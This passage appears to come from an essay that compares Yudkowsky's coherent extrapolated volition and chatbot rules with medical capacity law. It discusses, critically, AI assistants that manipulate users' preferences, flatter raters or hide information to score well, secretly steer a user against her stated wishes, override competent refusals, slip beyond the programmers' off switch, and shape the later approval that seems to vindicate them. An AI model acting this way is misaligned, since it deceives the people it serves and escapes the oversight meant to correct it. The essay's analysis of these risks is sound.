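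Coherent extrapolated volition can be classed with proposals that choose one version of the person as the correct one and judge every outcome by that version's values. Someone has to make a moral judgment about which version is correct. Even if they choose correctly, the AI can still change the person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He comes to hate the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because it is still serving his earlier ambition.

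Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence seems good. Anorexia, which they do not discuss, would be a natural example. A starving patient might score each week of treatment at −100 and, once recovered, score it at +100. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, yet most people would trust the recovered patient and distrust the converted Bob. They must be relying on something outside the model, such as the fact that starvation impairs thought, or the belief that conspiracy theories are false and health is good.

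The rule in the last row protects Bob from every kind of unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues favour looking for actions that satisfy it, but admit that it will often leave the AI unable to do anything. That would be a serious problem in medicine, because a doctor who followed the rule could never feed a patient who currently preferred to be left alone, even if she would otherwise die within days and might recover if fed.

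### Rules for the chatbots people use now

Developers already influence their users' wishes to some extent. Many train language models by having people compare finished answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to scoring by final opinion, because a model can do well by hiding information or flattering the person judging it. They think this may help explain why chatbots so often tell people what they want to hear.

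Some developers also publish rules for how their models should treat people. *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its chatbot, Claude. Amanda Askell wrote most of the document, with help from Carlsmith, the philosopher who had questioned the authority of idealized selves five years earlier.

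On autonomy, Claude's constitution is quite close to the Mental Capacity Act's presumption of capacity. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* quotes a passage asking Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". But according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's Constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

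Suppose Hannah asks a chatbot to help her eat less and does not mention her anorexia. A chatbot that treats her as a capable adult will help, while one that recognises the illness and takes account of her long-term flourishing will decline. This is an inference from the two principles, not a report of what Claude does. Her doctor could weigh her, but the chatbot has only what she types. Whatever it does, Hannah keeps more freedom than she would under a court order. A chatbot that declines to help her diet is like a doctor who declines a request for assisted dying, since neither restrains anyone. Pretending to help while secretly steering her towards eating more would be worse than declining, because she could not object to what she did not know about.

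Anthropic also changed its instructions for Claude from what was mostly a list of principles in 2023 to a version that explains the reasons behind them. The Decoder reports the company's example of a fixed rule that could backfire: always recommending professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. Anthropic feared that a model trained on such rules would put following procedure ahead of helping. Hannah has been seeing professionals for 21 years, so she would learn nothing new from a standard referral. But a fixed rule is easy to check, and a model that uses its own judgment may misjudge the user who most needs a referral.

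For now, the document ranks safety, which chiefly means not undermining human oversight, above Claude's own ethical judgment. Anthropic's reason is that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that no one has noticed. This is also a reason not to let a model override users based on its theory of what they really want. But this oversight lets people correct the model in general, and a user who thinks the model has misjudged her would still need a way to have her objection heard.

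Published rules are also poor evidence of how AI systems behave in conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* warns that Claude's answers might not always live up to the document. In January 2026, ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* noted that OpenAI was facing lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged self-harm. If the claims are true, ChatGPT made the opposite mistake to an overbearing doctor, by going along with a wish it should have questioned and perhaps strengthening it.

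### Clinical safeguards and their counterparts in AI

Comparing Yudkowsky's proposal with the clinical cases is useful because courts and legislatures have had to decide what protection people need when someone else acts on their supposed real wishes. Yudkowsky was not writing about medicine, so any such comparison is an inference.

| Safeguard for patients | Nearest counterpart in Yudkowsky's proposal | Main difference |
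|---|---|---|
| A finding of incapacity before anyone overrides a refusal | None | The AI would extrapolate the wishes of people with and without capacity |
| An independent decider | The Last Judge | The judge would approve or reject the whole outcome once, not hear individual cases |
| A hearing for the person | The person's wishes are part of what the AI extrapolates | The person could not answer the AI's conclusions |
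| The least force that will work | Caution about steering people, and only a few background rules | Yudkowsky doubted whether to build this in from the start |
| Time limits and review | The system can rewrite itself or shut down | Predicted wishes would trigger this, and the programmers' off switch would be gone |
| Follow-up of outcomes | A search for actions that people would later regret | The regret is predicted, not observed |

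The most important gap is that Yudkowsky's AI would not have to find a person incapable before overriding his refusal. In England, a competent Jehovah's Witness can refuse blood even if every doctor in the hospital is sure that he would accept it after longer reflection. The AI could in principle impose something he refused if it calculated that humanity's extrapolated wishes required it. It might instead protect refusals like his, but he would have no right to that protection beforehand.

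Today's chatbots have a partly similar rule, which is to treat users as capable adults. They cannot properly assess a user's capacity from a few typed messages, so they have good reason to offer information or decline a request rather than secretly work against her stated wishes. A court could not use the rule that Carroll and colleagues favour, but a developer might well adopt it for ordinary matters such as Alice's burger, where doing nothing is rarely fatal.

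Patients did not always get these safeguards either, as the cases of LV and Patricia showed. But Patricia's family could return to court and have the orders lifted. Once Yudkowsky's AI was running, a similar family's objection would count only if the AI had already predicted it.

### What an AI could know, and what it could distort

In some ways an AI would be better placed than a judge who relies on a few psychiatrists. It could read everything Hannah had written, ask her the same question every morning for a year, and notice whether her answers changed with her weight. It could compare her with thousands of other patients and keep thinking about her case, without tiring, long after a judge would have had to rule. But if it had learned from what people write, it might tend, as people do, to assume that other people's true selves hold its own values.

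Even with more knowledge, the AI would have to estimate how untreated patients fare from the same flawed comparisons that researchers use now, unless it found something they had missed. However long it thought, it would also need a view about which changes to Hannah would count as improvements.

An AI system could also affect far more people than the courts do. Massachusetts courts commit thousands of people a year for addiction treatment, and the English force-feeding rulings concern a few dozen patients at most. A widely used assistant could act on the supposed real wishes of 100 million people, nearly all of whom have capacity. If it misjudged one in a thousand, it would be wrong about 100,000 people, who might all share the same unusual values. When judges disagree, as they did about Patricia, people can see that the question is hard, but a single AI might make the same mistake everywhere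 without anybody disagreeing.

An AI could also influence the approval that would seem to prove it right. A hospital has some influence over what patients later say about it, but after discharge they may hear from friends, newspapers and other doctors that the hospital was wrong. Alice's assistant might choose her news, draft her messages and answer her questions about whether to trust it. If she thanked it in five years, her thanks would be much weaker evidence than a former patient's. Researchers could compare her with people who had never used such an assistant, but only while enough of those people remained.
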